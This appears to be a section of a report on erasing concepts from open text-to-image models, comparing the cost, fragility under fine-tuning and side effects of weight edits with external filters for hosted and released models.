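People rarely use open models as released. They load versions that others have fine-tuned for portraits or anime, add small adapters for a particular style, and use them to edit existing pictures.

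A fine-tuned version is a complete set of weights, so loading it removes any edit the company made to the original. The company has to repeat the edit on every version it offers. On one GPU, erasing one concept from 1,000 versions would take 100 minutes with UCE and about 74 days with ESD. ESD would also produce more than three terabytes of edited models. UCE's speed therefore matters much more for a service with a large library than for a single model.

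Style adapters change the model after the company has edited it. Their makers usually trained them on the original weights, so they may work less well on the edited ones. They may also push the model back towards something that the company removed. The quality scores in erasure papers come mostly from the edited model without adapters, so they don't show how often either problem occurs. To find out, the company would have to test the edited model with its most popular adapters.

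Editing tools weaken any defence that depends on the prompt. A customer can upload a picture and ask for a new background without naming the person in it. A defence that acts mainly on a name, such as ESD-x or an adapter that switches on when the name appears, then has no name to act on. Wang and colleagues designed ACE with this case in mind.

### Erased concepts can return

Fine-tuning an edited model can unintentionally bring back what the developer removed. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on unrelated images and found that erased concepts returned. In one test, after MACE had removed ten celebrities, even brief fine-tuning on a small set of images brought recognition of them back to between 12% and 16%, and more images or more steps raised it further. Erased concepts can also appear in response to unrelated prompts. After MACE had removed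 cars, a fine-tuned version of the model produced a car when asked for a photo of an airplane.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that many concepts share. Erasure methods often change those weights only slightly, so further training can move them back far enough for the model to generate the erased concept again. In *No Safe Dose*, even a model trained without unsafe images became less safe after fine-tuning on safe images.

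*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that many users who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes don't know that they may be weakening its safeguards. It adds that the same thing can happen on the servers of companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, even though they keep the weights to themselves. A host that lets customers train on their own photographs therefore can't assume that control of the weights keeps an erasure intact. The host should test the model again after each customer's training run, or at least check the pictures that the new version makes.

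*SPQR* (2025) is a benchmark that scores a defended model on safety, obedience to the prompt and image quality, then repeats the safety test after harmless fine-tuning. The fine-tuning runs include general images, prompts in other languages and specialised subjects. Across several defences and datasets, fine-tuning often made the model more useful but less safe, and the paper calls a person who causes this an "unintentional attacker".

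ResAlign is designed to keep a concept erased through later fine-tuning. Koma and colleagues measured the side effects of two versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both versions removed nudity from the images for all the test prompts. The table's rows are ordered roughly from the prompts least related to nudity to the most related.

| Measure | Base model | ResAlign (quality) | ResAlign (removal) |
|---|---|---|---|
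| FID on COCO captions (lower is better) | 17.87 | 18.49 | 18.66 |
| T2I-CompBench++ average | 0.321 | 0.312 | 0.303 |
| CLIP score on neutral prompts | 0.247 | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Match to harmless rewrites of nude prompts | 0.273 | 0.242 | 0.160 |

Both versions appear to lose little quality on general prompts, but they differ greatly on prompts close to the erased concept. The version tuned for removal lost 41% of its score on harmless rewrites, many of which ask for ordinary pictures of people. Someone who fine-tunes that version to make portraits would start with a model much worse at them than the original.

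Koma and colleagues measured these drawbacks before any further training, so their figures don't show whether the quality version is less resistant to it. A company choosing between the two should fine-tune both and compare the results.

### Hosted services and released weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides which weights to use, can put classifiers before and after them, and can change its rules without involving its customers. A developer who publishes the weights has none of these powers afterwards. Lu and colleagues write that filters and guidance are effective when people can reach a model only through a service, but that anyone with the code can easily get around them. Safe Latent Diffusion, for instance, has a setting that turns it off. A company can keep it on when it hosts the model itself, though this requires an extra prediction per step.

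The developer of a released model therefore has to rely on filtered training data or changed weights, and neither is permanent. Leghettas and Püschel write that adversarial prompts and further fine-tuning can recover erased concepts, and that an erased model "should not be the only safeguard". But people who download the weights and run them at home usually do so without any other safeguard.

Erasure is still useful in a downloadable model, because most people who download one don't try to defeat its defences and so get its default behaviour. But the side effects reach every user, while determined users can remove the protection. The trade-off is therefore worse for a developer who publishes the model than for one who runs it as a hosted service.

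Published practice also differs between developers that host their models and those that release the weights. OpenAI keeps its image generators on its own servers and uses refusals and filters. By 2026 it had also trained one mode of its generator to answer adversarial requests with a safe picture. Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1 Pro, another hosted model, has an adjustable safety tolerance. Stability AI publishes its weights and has relied on removing explicit images from the training data.

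The developers have published little about the side effects of these measures. Stability AI described the harm from its filter but published no measurements, and OpenAI's 2022 comparison of filtered and unfiltered copies covered an earlier generator. The false-refusal rates that OpenAI published in 2025 do not measure whether the pictures that were still generated got worse.

### The case for filters alone

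For a hosted service, there is a strong case for relying on external filters alone. They leave the generator unchanged, so a request that passes them produces the same picture the base model would have made. The company can add a name to a filter without retraining the generator, see which rule blocked a request, and reverse a mistake. One filter can also serve every fine-tuned version in the library.

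Chen and colleagues found that filters based on word lists or toxicity scores work badly. They generated pictures from four sets of prompts and had three experts label each picture for nudity, violence or horror. An automatic scorer rated all 500 prompts from the forum 4chan as highly toxic, yet only 23% of their pictures were unsafe, perhaps because many of the prompts expressed opinions and described nothing to draw. The scorer rated about 1% of 404 prompts from Lexica, a search site for generated images, as highly toxic, but 54% of their pictures were unsafe. A filter that blocked highly toxic prompts would therefore have refused all the 4chan prompts and allowed nearly all the Lexica ones.

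Filters that examine the finished picture avoid this problem. They can be very accurate for faces, and Moon and colleagues used a celebrity detector with a reported accuracy of 98%. For characters and styles, they showed a vision-language model three example pictures and asked it about a fourth. The two models they tested were right 83% and 85% of the time on Disney characters, and 82% and 76% on artists' styles.

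Errors of that size matter because most requests have nothing to do with the list. Suppose customers make 100,000 pictures a day and 100 of them show a listed character. If the filter catches 85 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks 999 pictures by mistake. Checking the prompt first would leave fewer pictures for the filter to judge, but it would miss prompts that describe a character without naming it.

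### The case for layers

A second defence can catch some of what a filter misses. If a prompt filter misses 5% of requests for nudity and an edited model draws nudity for 10% of the requests it receives, only 0.5% would get through both, provided their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes are often related, though. A filter and an edit that both work on the text encoder's vectors may fail on the same unusual prompts, so the real figure would be higher. A filter on the finished picture is a better addition to an edited model, because it doesn't depend on how the prompt was worded.

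Editing a model's weights with ESD when it already has filters makes it worse at combining objects for every customer, but helps only with the few unwanted requests that the filters would have missed. Chen and colleagues suggest guidance methods for developers with little computing power, but warn that users may easily get around them, which is a problem where security matters. For a company that already has good filters, an edit makes sense mainly if it does little damage to the model or if the content is serious enough to justify the damage.

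Keeping the edit in a separate adapter could reduce the damage to composition. The company could run the original weights for requests that its prompt filter rates as clearly harmless and attach the adapter only for doubtful ones, so the damage would affect only a small share of requests. A GEM adapter for FLUX.1 dev would take up almost no extra memory. Some of the doubtful requests would still be harmless, and the people who sent them might get a picture with something missing. The company could tell them when it has attached the adapter.
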